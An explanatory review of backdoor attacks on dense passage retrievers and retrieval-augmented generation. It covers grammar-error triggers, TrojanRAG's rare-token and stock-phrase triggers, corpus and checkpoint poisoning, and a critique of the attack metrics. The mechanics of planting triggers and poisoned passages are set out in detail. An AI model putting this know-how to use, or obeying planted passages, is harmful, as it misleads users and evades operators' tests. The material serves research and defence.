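# Trigger and backdoor attacks on dense retrieval models

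## Dense retrieval and what a backdoor in it means

A dense retriever searches a collection of texts by meaning rather than by shared words. A neural network called an encoder turns the user's query into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. An encoder has already done the same for every passage in the collection, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

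A backdoor in such a model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when a query contains a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger may be a grammar error, an odd word, a phrase or a whole topic. The model returns the right passages for a clean query, one without the trigger, but returns passages the attacker chose when the trigger is present. Whoever runs the search will probably not notice, because ordinary tests use clean queries.

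### Two encoders and one score

BM25, the older search method, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where BM25 struggles. The question asks who the "bad guy" is in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the passage with the answer says "villain". The paper's system, Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), can match the two because it compares vectors instead of words.

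DPR has two encoders, one for queries and one for passages. Both start as copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, and each turns its input into a vector of 768 numbers. The score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

A network that read the query and the passage together could score the match more accurately, but it would have to run once per passage for every new query. Keeping the encoders separate allows the passage vectors to be computed in advance and stored in an index. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Computing all the vectors took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the index took another 8.5 hours on one server. The system could then handle 995 queries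 a second, returning the 100 highest-scoring passages for each. Ranking passages by score and keeping the first *k* is called top-*k* search.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. DPR lost to BM25 on SQuAD, one of the five test sets. The DPR paper suggests this may be partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

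A dense retriever ranks each passage using only the query's vector and the passage's vector, so anyone who can shift either one can change which passages it returns.

### How the encoders learn

Training uses pairs of a query and its correct passage, together with some wrong passages, called negatives. The training objective, the contrastive loss, pulls the query towards the correct passage and pushes it away from the negatives. For a query *q*, a correct passage *p*⁺ and *n* negatives, DPR minimises

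$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

As a small example, suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 768. The query is (1, 2), its correct passage is (2, 1), and two negatives are (1, 1) and (2, −1). The scores are 4, 3 and 0. Raising *e* to those powers gives 54.6, 20.1 and 1.0, which add up to 75.7. The correct passage's share is 0.72, and the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to reduce the loss. If the scores later became 5, 1 and 0, the share would be 0.98 and the loss about 0.02.

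The example also shows why the choice of negatives matters. Training pushes down each negative's score in proportion to that negative's share of the total, so an obviously wrong passage has almost no effect on the encoders. Here the near miss has a share of 0.27 and the distant passage 0.01, so the near miss counts twenty times as much.

In-batch negatives are the correct passages for the other queries in a training batch, used as wrong passages for the current query. A batch of 128 query-passage pairs therefore gives each query 127 negatives with hardly any extra computation. Hard negatives are passages that look relevant but are not. DPR uses BM25 to find passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer. These tend to be on the same topic, and *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) explains that this encourages the model to learn finer distinctions.

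Better negatives improve accuracy substantially. On the development questions of Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues got a top-5 accuracy of 42.6% with seven negatives per question drawn from the whole training set, 51.1% with seven from the same batch, and 55.8% with 127 from the batch. Adding one BM25 negative per question, shared across the batch, raised accuracy to 65.8%. In a smaller batch, a second BM25 negative brought no further gain. However, some hard negatives are actually relevant passages that annotators missed, as *RocketQA* (2020) points out, and that system adds a step to remove them.

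The formula does not depend on why a passage is correct. Any feature that a query and its correct passage share, and that the negatives lack, will lower the loss, whether that feature is subject matter or a writing habit. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor using grammar errors as the shared feature, and found that hard negatives made the retriever easier to attack.

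### What counts as a backdoor

The idea of a backdoor comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that read signs correctly, except that it reported a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker. They describe a hypothetical design with two parallel networks, one that classifies signs normally and one that detects the sticker, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot use this design because the user chooses the architecture, but training on poisoned examples can find weights that do both tasks in one ordinary network.

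*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a backdoored model as one that works properly on normal inputs and produces the attacker's output on inputs that contain the trigger. The first condition separates a backdoor from plain sabotage of the training data, which lowers accuracy for everybody and so shows up on a validation set. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example because the model has learned to react to a modification fixed in advance, whereas the attacker behind an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and works out a new modification for each input.

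Backdoor attacks on text classifiers came next. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a whole sentence as the trigger in film reviews and reached about 95% success after poisoning 1% of the training data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, switched to rare, meaningless tokens such as "cf", because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and later training would overwrite it. In most of their sentiment tests, the tokens made the model classify every negative sentence as positive, even after the victim had trained it further on clean data. But stray tokens and repeated sentences look odd, and simple filters catch them. Qi and colleagues therefore used sentence structure as the trigger. They paraphrased the training texts into a pattern that was rare in the data, one that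 opens with a subordinate clause, so that the poisoned texts read like normal prose. Against one defence, this trigger kept a success rate above 90% while the inserted ones fell to about 50%, but it required poisoning 20 to 30% of the training data. Researchers still use both the rare-word and the syntactic triggers as standard test attacks, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

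Triggers have since become more abstract. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort them by level, from characters and words up to syntax, meaning and style, and consider the last three stealthier. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger consists of small strings scattered over a conversation.

### From a fixed label to a ranking

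A classifier chooses from a small set of labels. The classifiers that Qi and colleagues attacked had two or four labels, and the attacker's label was available for every input. The backdoor only had to raise that label's score above the scores of the other one or three.

A retriever outputs a ranking of the whole collection rather than a class label, so the attacker tries to place a chosen passage *p̂* near the top. This passage appears in the top *k* for a triggered query *q\** only if fewer than *k* other passages have a higher inner product with *q\**. With *k* = 5 and DPR's Wikipedia index of 21 million passages, at most four others can score higher. The other passages include the correct one, which training has moved closer to queries like this one. The attacker also needs *p̂* to stay outside the top *k* for the same query without the trigger.

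The attacker also has a weaker training signal than in classification. A poisoned example for a classifier includes the target label, while one for a retriever only moves a query towards one passage and away from a few hundred others. The millions of passages that *p̂* must later outrank are not in that batch. Long and colleagues therefore describe contrastive loss as weaker supervision than classification loss. They expected it to make the backdoor harder to plant, and were surprised by how well the model learned it.

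Unlike a classifier, a retriever takes two inputs, so an attacker can put the trigger in the passage as well as in the query. The encoders then only need to learn to match texts that contain the trigger, and the attacker can write the passages later, on any subject. Other attacks put the trigger only in the query and tie it to one fixed document or to irrelevant documents.

The two cases also differ in who supplies the trigger. A spammer who has backdoored a spam filter puts the trigger in his own message. In a search system, the query usually comes from an innocent user, so the trigger has to be something people type on their own or something the attacker can get into their queries another way. It must be common enough to fire and rare enough that nobody notices a pattern. Grammar errors and topics meet the first requirement much better than a meaningless token, which users rarely type.

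### What a bad passage can do

If a person reads the results, the harm comes from the passage itself, such as the spam and hate speech that Long and colleagues have in mind. Increasingly, the results go to a language model instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the retriever fetches a handful of passages, the system puts them into the model's prompt next to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from them. The attack exploits the fact that the model is meant to rely on these passages.

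*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 64 papers that focus on attacks on retrieval-augmented generation systems. A planted passage may state a falsehood that the model repeats, or contain instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user. Some passages make the model refuse to answer a legitimate question. If the model can take actions, any of these passages can lead to an unsafe one. In systems that search repeatedly, a passage also influences what the model looks up next and when it stops searching.

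Retrieving an attacker's passage does not always cause harm, because the language model may ignore it or rely instead on good passages retrieved with it. The rate at which the passage is retrieved is therefore an upper limit on how often it causes harm, and the two need to be measured separately.

### Three ways in

An attacker may have access to the training data, the published checkpoint (the file of trained weights that others download), or the corpus that the victim searches. The attacks in the literature differ mainly in which of these they need.

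In training-data poisoning, an attacker with access only to the training data alters some of the query–passage pairs and waits for the victim to train on them. The attacker never sees the weights and does not choose the batch size or the negatives, so Long and colleagues tried their attack under several training set-ups.

An attacker who controls the checkpoint has much more power, because they train the model themselves and can change the data, the loss and the weights. The victim receives a finished model.

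Corpus access lets an attacker add passages but not change the encoders. An attacker with only this access must write passages that a clean encoder will rank highly, which is corpus poisoning without a backdoor. An attacker without corpus access can still plant a backdoor, but can only use it to promote passages already in the corpus.

Long and colleagues use access to both the training data and the corpus. They poison the training pairs so that the encoders learn the trigger, then add a small number of passages to the collection for the model to retrieve when the trigger appears. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, attack through the checkpoint alone. Their victim downloads the backdoored retriever and runs it over an unmodified collection, such as scientific papers or official documentation, which an attacker can copy but not edit. The backdoor then ranks useful evidence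 low or repeatedly promotes one existing document. They also compare other attacks by the access each needs. TrojanRAG, from 2024, links triggers to malicious passages and needs those passages in the corpus, while PoisonedRAG needs access only to the corpus.

Most attacks so far target the corpus. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 act first on the stored knowledge and only five on the retrieval step. This split somewhat understates the number of backdoors, because the survey lists each paper under only one heading and at least one of the 42 papers backdoors the retriever.

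The checkpoint route is plausible because training a good retriever takes money and computing time, so people download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues call this common practice, but they cite other research papers rather than a count of deployed systems. The practice is at least easy to exploit. Kurita and colleagues note that an attacker could pose as a mirror for well-known weights or offer a version specialised for some field. A careful user who tested the download on held-out questions would still miss the backdoor, because a backdoored model is designed to perform well on ordinary questions.

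Training a retriever in-house protects against backdoors less than it seems to, because teams often start with weights someone else trained. Karpukhin and colleagues needed as few as 1,000 training pairs to beat BM25, which seems feasible for many teams, but they started from BERT, and a team that copies them would too. At least in text classifiers, a backdoor in the starting weights can survive later training.

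### Counting successes

Three measures recur in this literature, all computed over the top *k* results for each query. Retrieval accuracy is the share of queries with a correct passage in those results. The attack success rate, ASR@*k*, is the share with at least one attacker passage in them. Long and colleagues add safe retrieval accuracy, the share with a correct passage and no attacker passage in the top *k*.

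Suppose that someone runs ten triggered queries through a backdoored retriever and looks at the top five results of each.

| Queries | Correct passage in top 5? | Attacker passage in top 5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | yes | no |
| 5 to 7 | yes | yes |
| 8 and 9 | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no |

Queries 1 to 7 have a correct passage, so retrieval accuracy is 70%. Queries 5 to 9 have an attacker passage, so ASR@5 is 50%. Only queries 1 to 4 have a correct passage and no attacker passage, so safe retrieval accuracy is 40%.

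Suppose the clean versions of the same ten queries retrieve eight correct passages and no attacker passage. Retrieval accuracy and safe retrieval accuracy are then both 80%, and ASR@5 is zero. With the triggered queries, safe retrieval accuracy falls by half, to 40%, while retrieval accuracy falls only to 70%. Someone who watched retrieval accuracy alone could easily mistake that smaller drop for the normal effect of clumsy wording.

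The overlap in queries 5 to 7 has no counterpart in a classifier, where a successful attack replaces the right label with a wrong one. A retriever can return the right passage and the attacker's passage together, so accuracy and attack success can both be high and must be measured separately.

ASR@*k* never falls as *k* grows, because a longer list has more room for attacker passages, so a rate at *k* = 50 is not comparable with one at *k* = 5. Safe retrieval accuracy can rise or fall as *k* grows, since the longer list may add the correct passage, an attacker passage, or both. Even a clean model can have a nonzero ASR, because an attacker passage that happens to suit the query can reach the top *k* without a backdoor. The baseline for a backdoored model is therefore the ASR of a clean model searching the same poisoned corpus.

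## Grammar errors as a trigger: how often it works

Long and colleagues built a backdoor by training the encoders to match text that contains grammar errors with other text that contains them. A user who makes a grammar mistake in a query may then get back one of the attacker's passages, which also contain errors.

### Results on five question sets

In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, an early version of their grammar-error paper, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained DPR on data in which 20% of the query-passage pairs contained errors. The collection was the English Wikipedia that the original DPR searched, about 21 million passages. They added errors to 10,000 randomly chosen passages (0.048% of the collection) and treated these as the attacker's.

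Long and colleagues took test questions from five datasets: Natural Questions, SQuAD, WebQuestions (built from Google's search suggestions), CuratedTREC (from question-answering contests and websites) and TriviaQA (trivia questions from the web). They tested the backdoored retriever on the questions as written and with errors added. The accuracies on questions with errors come from a later revision of the paper. All figures in the table are percentages, and both accuracies are for the top five results.

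| Question set | Retriever and queries | Retrieval accuracy | Safe retrieval accuracy | ASR@5 | ASR@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | ordinary, clean | 68.50 | 68.14 | 0.53 | 2.08 |
| | backdoored, clean | 67.37 | 67.06 | 0.53 | 2.33 |
| | backdoored, faulty | 47.89 | 42.60 | 18.92 | 46.04 |
| WebQuestions | ordinary, clean | 59.50 | 59.50 | 0.05 | 1.97 |
| | backdoored, clean | 59.74 | 59.65 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
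| | backdoored, faulty | 47.64 | 44.54 | 12.50 | 35.29 |
| CuratedTREC | ordinary, clean | 69.88 | 69.74 | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| | backdoored, clean | 68.88 | 68.73 | 0.43 | 3.60 |
| | backdoored, faulty | 56.77 | 53.46 | 8.79 | 31.12 |
| TriviaQA | ordinary, clean | 70.51 | 70.42 | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| | backdoored, clean | 71.09 | 70.75 | 0.79 | 4.72 |
| | backdoored, faulty | 57.61 | 39.92 | 41.89 | 73.49 |
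| SQuAD | ordinary, clean | 33.48 | 33.42 | 0.20 | 1.77 |
| | backdoored, clean | 34.06 | 33.68 | 1.46 | 6.12 |
| | backdoored, faulty | 22.98 | 14.44 | 52.22 | 74.02 |

On clean queries, the backdoored DPR's retrieval accuracy is within 1.2 points of the ordinary model's on all five datasets, and slightly higher on three. When queries contain grammar errors, the share with an attacker passage in the top five results (ASR@5) ranges from 8.79% on CuratedTREC to 52.22% on SQuAD. The SQuAD figure is more than twice the share of those queries with a correct passage in the top five.

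Long and colleagues do not explain why the attack's success rate differs so much between datasets. ASR@5 rises with the number of training questions, from 1,100 in CuratedTREC to 70,100 in SQuAD, so perhaps a retriever trained on more poisoned pairs learns the trigger better. But Natural Questions and TriviaQA are almost the same size, and the rate on TriviaQA is more than twice as high. Question length may also matter, since TriviaQA's questions tend to be long and have room for more errors. On SQuAD, the attacker's passages also have weaker passages to outrank, because DPR finds a correct passage for only a third of the clean questions.

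The backdoor also has a small effect on clean queries. On clean SQuAD questions, ASR@50 is 6.12% with the backdoor and 1.77% without it, and on TriviaQA it triples. Long and colleagues say the backdoored model keeps almost all attacker passages out of the results for clean queries, even at *k* = 50. This is fair for Natural Questions but slightly overstated for SQuAD.

All of these results come from training with a mix of in-batch and hard negatives, and the victim's choice of negatives strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. On faulty WebQuestions queries, ASR@5 was 3.45% with in-batch negatives alone and 59.94% with hard negatives alone. However, training with hard negatives alone may not suit the attacker, because 14.47% of clean queries also had an attacker passage in the top five.

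The poisoning rate of 0.048% makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker has to slip ten thousand passages into Wikipedia, or into a company's document store, without anyone noticing. The rate is also a poor guide to how well the attack will work. In smaller experiments on WebQuestions, Long and colleagues kept the rate the same but cut the collection to 210,000 passages and the number of poisoned passages to 100. ASR@5 fell from 12.50% to 6.59%, and ASR@50 from 35.29% to 15.26%. A likely reason is that the trigger adds a roughly fixed bonus to a passage's score. In a larger collection the best scores are closer together, so the same bonus moves a passage above more of the other passages.

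An ASR of 50% also doesn't mean that half the users are misled. In the main experiment, the attacker's passages are random Wikipedia text with errors added, and most have nothing to do with the question. In one example from Long and colleagues, an ungrammatical question about Jessica Simpson's husband retrieves a passage about the DVD commentary for a television episode, and a reader would skip that passage.

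### Chance and the missing control

If the retriever paid no attention to errors, the attacker's 10,000 passages would be scattered more or less at random through the ranking. The probability that at least one is in the top *k* would then be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10{,}000}{21{,}015{,}324}\right)^{k}$$

The chance level is 0.24% for the top five and about 2.4% for the top 50. The ordinary DPR is close to this on clean queries, with an ASR@50 of 1.58% to 2.16% across the five sets, so errors in a passage barely affect its rank when the query is clean. The backdoored DPR's ASR@50 of 46.04% on Natural Questions queries with grammar errors is about twenty times the chance level.

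However, those two results differ in both the retriever and the queries, since the second retriever has a backdoor and its queries have errors. An ordinary encoder probably captures some of a text's style along with its subject, so it might match faulty queries with faulty passages to some extent without any poisoning. Running an ordinary DPR on the faulty queries would test this, but Long and colleagues report no such test in either version of the paper.

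They did run this control on Contriever, a retriever first trained without labelled query-passage pairs. These are the results on faulty queries.

| Retriever | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Contriever | 0.38% | 1.56% | 3.45% | 8.86% |
| Backdoored Contriever | 3.19% | 8.86% | 15.90% | 35.54% |

The backdoor adds about 27 points to ASR@25, and the remaining 9 points would be there without it. Those 9 points look high, since attacker passages make up 0.048% of the collection and chance would give only 1.2% at *k* = 25. An ordinary retriever may rank passages with grammar errors higher when the query also has errors.

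The more likely explanation is that attacker passages made up a larger share of the collection in this test, although Long and colleagues do not give the share. A retriever that preferred faulty passages would push them towards first place, but the ordinary Contriever spreads them evenly. They take 0.38% of first places, and an ASR@25 of 8.86% works out at about 0.37% per place. Random placement would produce this pattern if 0.37% of the collection were the attacker's. A widely used benchmark version of Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages, so ten thousand attacker passages would give that share. With the backdoored model, the attacker's share does fall with rank, from 3.19% at first place to an average of about 1.8% over the top 25.

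If this reading is right, faulty queries barely increase the retrieval of faulty passages without the backdoor, and nearly all of DPR's high ASR is due to the backdoor. The DPR control would still be worth running, because this evidence comes from a different retriever and Long and colleagues leave it unclear whether the ordinary Contriever received the same 1,000 steps of further training as the backdoored one.

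The backdoor was also easier to notice in Contriever than in DPR. On clean queries, Contriever's top-100 recall fell from 81.49% to 76.93%, a larger drop than DPR had on any of the five datasets. Long and colleagues call the clean and backdoored versions comparable, but an operator who had both could see the difference.

### What the errors cost by themselves

Retrieval accuracy also falls when queries contain errors. On Natural Questions, the backdoored DPR ranks a correct passage in the top five for 67.37% of clean queries and 47.89% of those with errors. The backdoor does not explain the whole gap.

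Dense retrievers handle badly written queries poorly even without an attack. *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem and notes that mistyped queries are widespread in real search. Misspellings do damage partly because a model like BERT splits an unfamiliar spelling into fragments that carry little of the word's meaning. A grammar error usually swaps one real word for another, so it probably does less damage, but it can still change the question's meaning, for example when "before" becomes "after".

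The published results limit how much of the lost accuracy the attacker's passages can explain. An attacker passage can push the correct one out of the top five only if it is in the top five itself. This is the case for 18.92% of Natural Questions queries with grammar errors. For 5.29% of the queries, the top five contains both an attacker passage and the correct one; this is the difference between retrieval accuracy and safe retrieval accuracy. An attacker passage could therefore have displaced the correct one in at most 13.63% of the queries.

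If it did so every time, retrieval accuracy without the attacker's passages would be 61.52%, still almost 6 points below the accuracy for clean queries. The same calculation leaves at least 2.7 points unexplained on WebQuestions and 6.6 on CuratedTREC. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, attacker passages are frequent enough that they could account for the whole loss. The true unexplained loss is probably larger, because the retriever would have missed some of those correct passages anyway.

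This remainder comes from how the encoder represents a faulty query. Some of it is the weakness to errors that any dense retriever has, and some may be a side effect of the poisoning, if the encoder has learned to give more weight to errors and less to subject matter. The missing control would also separate these two causes, since only the first affects an ordinary DPR.

### What raises and lowers the rate

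On WebQuestions, Long and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training pairs from 5% to 50%. ASR generally rose with the share, except between 15% and 30%, where the uneven results may just be noise. ASR was highest at 50%, but someone inspecting the training data would easily notice that much poison. The paper's tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences in any of these tests deserve little weight.

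The added errors come from a table of 1,037 substitutions, taken from all 27 error types in NUCLE, a collection of essays by students in Singapore with the mistakes marked. Putting more errors into each sentence did not help the attack much, but shrinking the table weakened it a lot. Long and colleagues conclude that a broad range of errors makes the attack more effective and more widespread.

Their tests of single error types do not fit this conclusion well.

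| Type of error | ASR@5 | ASR@50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Word choice | 20.18% | 32.09% |
| Article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Noun number | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |

With all error types mixed, ASR@5 on WebQuestions was 6.59% in the small collection and 12.50% in the full one. Verb errors alone scored higher in both collections. A single kind of error is presumably easier for the encoders to learn than many different substitutions, and every full question has a verb to alter. Dropping the rarer substitutions from a mixed table differs from using a single error type, because the remaining mixture is less varied but no more consistent. So breadth may help within a mixture, but the evidence doesn't show that a mixture is the strongest trigger. A mixture does let more kinds of mistake trigger the attack, which matters to an attacker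 who cannot choose what users type.

Long and colleagues made the "word choice" errors by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, so these are not really grammar errors. They worked about as well as the verb errors. The encoders can evidently learn to match slightly odd wording even when the grammar is sound.

Long and colleagues also replaced the attacker's Wikipedia passages with 100 film reviews, again with errors added. This is closer to a real attack, in which the planted text would be spam or propaganda and wouldn't resemble the rest of the collection. The reviews did slightly better than the Wikipedia passages, with an ASR@5 of 9.10% against 6.59% and an ASR@50 of 17.18% against 15.26%. The trigger therefore doesn't seem to need passages in the collection's own style. But a hundred passages is a small sample, and a few reviews that suited many questions could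 account for the difference. Film reviews also contain many natural mistakes, which could add to the effect of the planted ones.

Long and colleagues repeated the attack with errors from a second collection, W&I, and got a slightly lower ASR. They describe W&I as the mistakes of native English speakers, in contrast to NUCLE's learners. This seems to be a mix-up, because W&I consists of texts that learners submitted to Write & Improve, an online writing tool. The native speakers' essays in the same release form a separate collection called LOCNESS. Unless Long and colleagues used the combined release, they tested two groups of learners and no native speakers.

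The main experiment used the same method to produce the errors in the training pairs, the attacker's passages and the test queries. Real users' mistakes don't come from the attacker's table of errors, so it would be more useful to know whether a backdoor trained on one group's errors also reacts to another group's.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in English. The results may not carry over to other languages, because the available errors differ. Chinese verbs, for instance, do not change form, so Chinese would have no equivalent of verb-form errors, one of the two strongest triggers in the English tests.

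### How often real queries contain the trigger

The experimenters introduced the errors in every faulty query in these experiments. An attacker's success in practice also depends on how many real queries contain errors, and there is little evidence on this. Long and colleagues say that precise data on search queries is unavailable. They rely on averages associated with Grammarly, a company that sells proofreading software: 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails.

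These figures support the attack less than they seem to. If each word in a seven-word query had a 39% chance of being wrong, 97% of queries would contain a mistake. Even at the email rate, 64% would. Attacker passages would appear in a large share of searches, and the operator would soon notice. Counts this high also presumably include errors in punctuation and capitalization, which people often leave out of search queries and have little to do with verb forms or articles.

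Spelling errors in queries are better documented, and earlier studies found them in about 10 to 20% of searches. But most misspellings would not be in a table of substitutions that recur in student essays, and search engines often correct spelling before they search, so the share of queries with a suitable grammar error could be well below 10%.

The clean test questions allow a rough estimate of how often natural mistakes trigger the backdoor. Many of these questions came from real people, so some probably contain errors. If those errors trigger the backdoor, the backdoored model should have a higher ASR on clean queries than the ordinary model. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, its ASR@50 is only 0.25 points higher. Adding errors to every question raises ASR@50 by about 44 points, so roughly 0.6% of the original questions seem to act as triggers. The same calculation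 gives 4 to 6% on the other four sets. These estimates are crude, because any added attack success on error-free questions would inflate them, and curated questions probably contain fewer errors than raw search queries. They are still far below what the Grammarly figures would suggest.

Real mistakes may also be milder than the artificial ones. Many users would make at most one error in a query, while the three faulty test queries that Long and colleagues print as examples each contain two errors in six to eleven words. One of them is "What college do John Nash went to?"

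Long and colleagues recognise that a trigger common enough to spread the attacker's passages widely could also expose the backdoor. Suppose a search service handles a million queries a day and its users behave like those behind Natural Questions, where the backdoor raises ASR@5 on queries with grammar errors by about 18 points. If 0.6% of queries act as triggers, the backdoor would put an attacker passage in the top five results of about 1,100 extra searches a day. At 6%, it would do so in about 11,000. Either number could be useful to a spammer, though even the larger one is only about 1% of searches. An operator who tests the retriever on a sample of real queries, with their errors left in, has a chance of catching the backdoor that testing only on error-free queries would not provide.

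## Rare tokens, stock phrases and topics as triggers in question answering

Long and colleagues measured how their backdoor changed a list of search results. Two attacks published later in 2024 added a language model that reads the results, and were measured by how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. One, TrojanRAG, uses meaningless tokens and common phrases as triggers. The other, by researchers at Thales, a French defence and electronics company, uses whole topics. Both are early demonstrations, mostly on small language models, and a retest of TrojanRAG produced much lower figures.

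### How TrojanRAG ties a trigger to an answer

In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who trains the retriever, adds passages to its collection and publishes the two together as a ready-made knowledge source. The victim then connects this package to a language model. The attacker doesn't change the language model or need to know anything about it.

TrojanRAG uses two kinds of trigger. The first is a meaningless token such as "cf", "mn" or "tq", like those Kurita and colleagues used against text classifiers. Only the attacker knows these tokens, and the attacker types one of them three times before a question. The second is a stock phrase such as "Can you tell me", which ordinary users type without knowing it is a trigger.

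The attack pairs each trigger with one question word and one false answer. A "who" question after "cf" should get the answer "Jordan", a "when" question after "mn" should get "2024", and a "where" question after "tq" should get "China". The stock phrases work the same way, so a user who asks "Can you tell me who" sang a certain song in *The Lion King 2* also gets "Jordan".

A language model will rarely give the attacker's false answer unless the retrieved text supports it. Cheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write five short passages for each targeted question that make the false answer sound plausible. For a question about the next Olympic Games, one passage says that the original host withdrew and China replaced it. On Natural Questions, they targeted 1,200 questions, about 2% of the training set, and added 6,000 passages to a collection of 5.2 million. The victim's language model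 reads the top five results, so a successful attack can fill all five with the attacker's text.

GPT-4 also condensed each question and its answer into a subject, a relation and an object, for example "China will hold the next Olympic Games". Cheng and colleagues call these sentences a knowledge graph, but they are short extra texts used as correct passages in training. Each contains little besides the question's subject and the answer, so its vector probably lies close to the question's. Adding them improved retrieval for clean questions as well as triggered ones, so some of TrojanRAG's good performance on clean questions may come from these sentences rather than from careful training of the backdoor.

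The training itself adds up several contrastive losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R_c(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i(\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the encoder's weights, and *R_c* is the loss on clean pairs, which keeps the retriever useful. Each *R_i* is the loss on questions that contain trigger *i*, treating the passages for that trigger's false answer as correct. With Vicuna, a chat model with seven billion parameters, 42.0% of responses to clean questions from Natural Questions contained the right answer when the retriever was clean, compared with 39.3% with the token backdoors and 43.8% with the phrase backdoors.

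### Whether the backdoors are orthogonal

Cheng and colleagues call this training "orthogonal". They mean that learning one backdoor does not disturb the others or spoil clean retrieval. In mathematics the word means "at right angles", and here it would apply to gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A small training step of size *λ* that lowers the loss of backdoor *i* changes the loss of backdoor *j* by about

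$$\Delta R_j \approx -\lambda\,\nabla R_i\cdot\nabla R_j$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step does not affect backdoor *j*. If they point in opposite directions, training the encoder on one backdoor weakens the other.

The published training procedure does not enforce orthogonality between the gradients of different tasks. It minimises the sum of the losses, as ordinary training on several tasks would. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that each update is orthogonal to the other tasks, which is what it needs to show. It starts from the claim that the questions for different triggers are statistically independent, but independent questions can still produce conflicting gradients. The proof also assumes convex losses, which a network like BERT does not have. Cheng and colleagues leave orthogonal gradients to future work.

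Their evidence is a set of plots of the vectors, reduced to a few dimensions. Queries with the same trigger form a cluster, away from the clean queries and from those with other triggers. This shows that the encoder distinguishes the triggers, but separate clusters can lie at any angle to each other, and the plots don't show gradients.

Another experiment fits the claim poorly. Cheng and colleagues swapped triggers between backdoors and also tried triggers that were not in the training data, and the attack still worked well. They present this as a strength, because the attacker can switch to a new trigger after publication. But if one backdoor responds to another's trigger, the two are not very separate. The results support a more modest claim, that one encoder can learn several false answers and still handle clean questions about as well as before.

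### From a retrieved passage to a false answer

Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's target, and call the share of such answers the exact-match rate. These are the rates for triggered questions from Natural Questions.

| Language model | No attack | Attacker's tokens | Stock phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
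| ChatGLM | 57.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma | 2.5% | 76.5% | 86.0% |

All these rates are multiples of half a point, so the test probably had about 200 questions. That gives a rate of 90% a margin of error of roughly four points, so the one-point gap between tokens and phrases on Vicuna could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the phrases succeeded less often than the tokens, at 61 to 67% compared with 74 to 78%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not protect it, and with tokens on Natural Questions, Vicuna's rate rose from 90% to 96.5%.

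The 57% for ChatGLM without an attack is strange. Cheng and colleagues write that the clean system gives few false alarms, yet more than half of its answers contain the attacker's target. They also report a keyword-matching rate, which gives partial credit for the longest sequence the answer shares with the target. Vicuna scores 45.7% on this measure even without an attack, so the measure is of little use for judging the backdoor.

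Even the stricter rate counts an answer such as "It was not Jordan" as a success. Later papers still search for the target in the answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026) also accepts paraphrases of the target, which a literal search would miss. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) repeats its evaluation with a language model as the judge and finds the same overall pattern. However, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separate answers that merely mention the target from those that endorse it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

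The "no attack" column is also a poor baseline for measuring the backdoor's effect. That system had neither the attacker's passages nor the backdoored encoder, so the rise from 5% to 90% combines the effects of both. The passages alone might explain much of the rise, because GPT-4 seems to have written them for the test questions. As a comparison for their own attack in *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) put fabricated passages into the collection of an unmodified retriever. The retriever found 48% of them, and GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer to 67% of the questions when its prompt asked only for a short answer.

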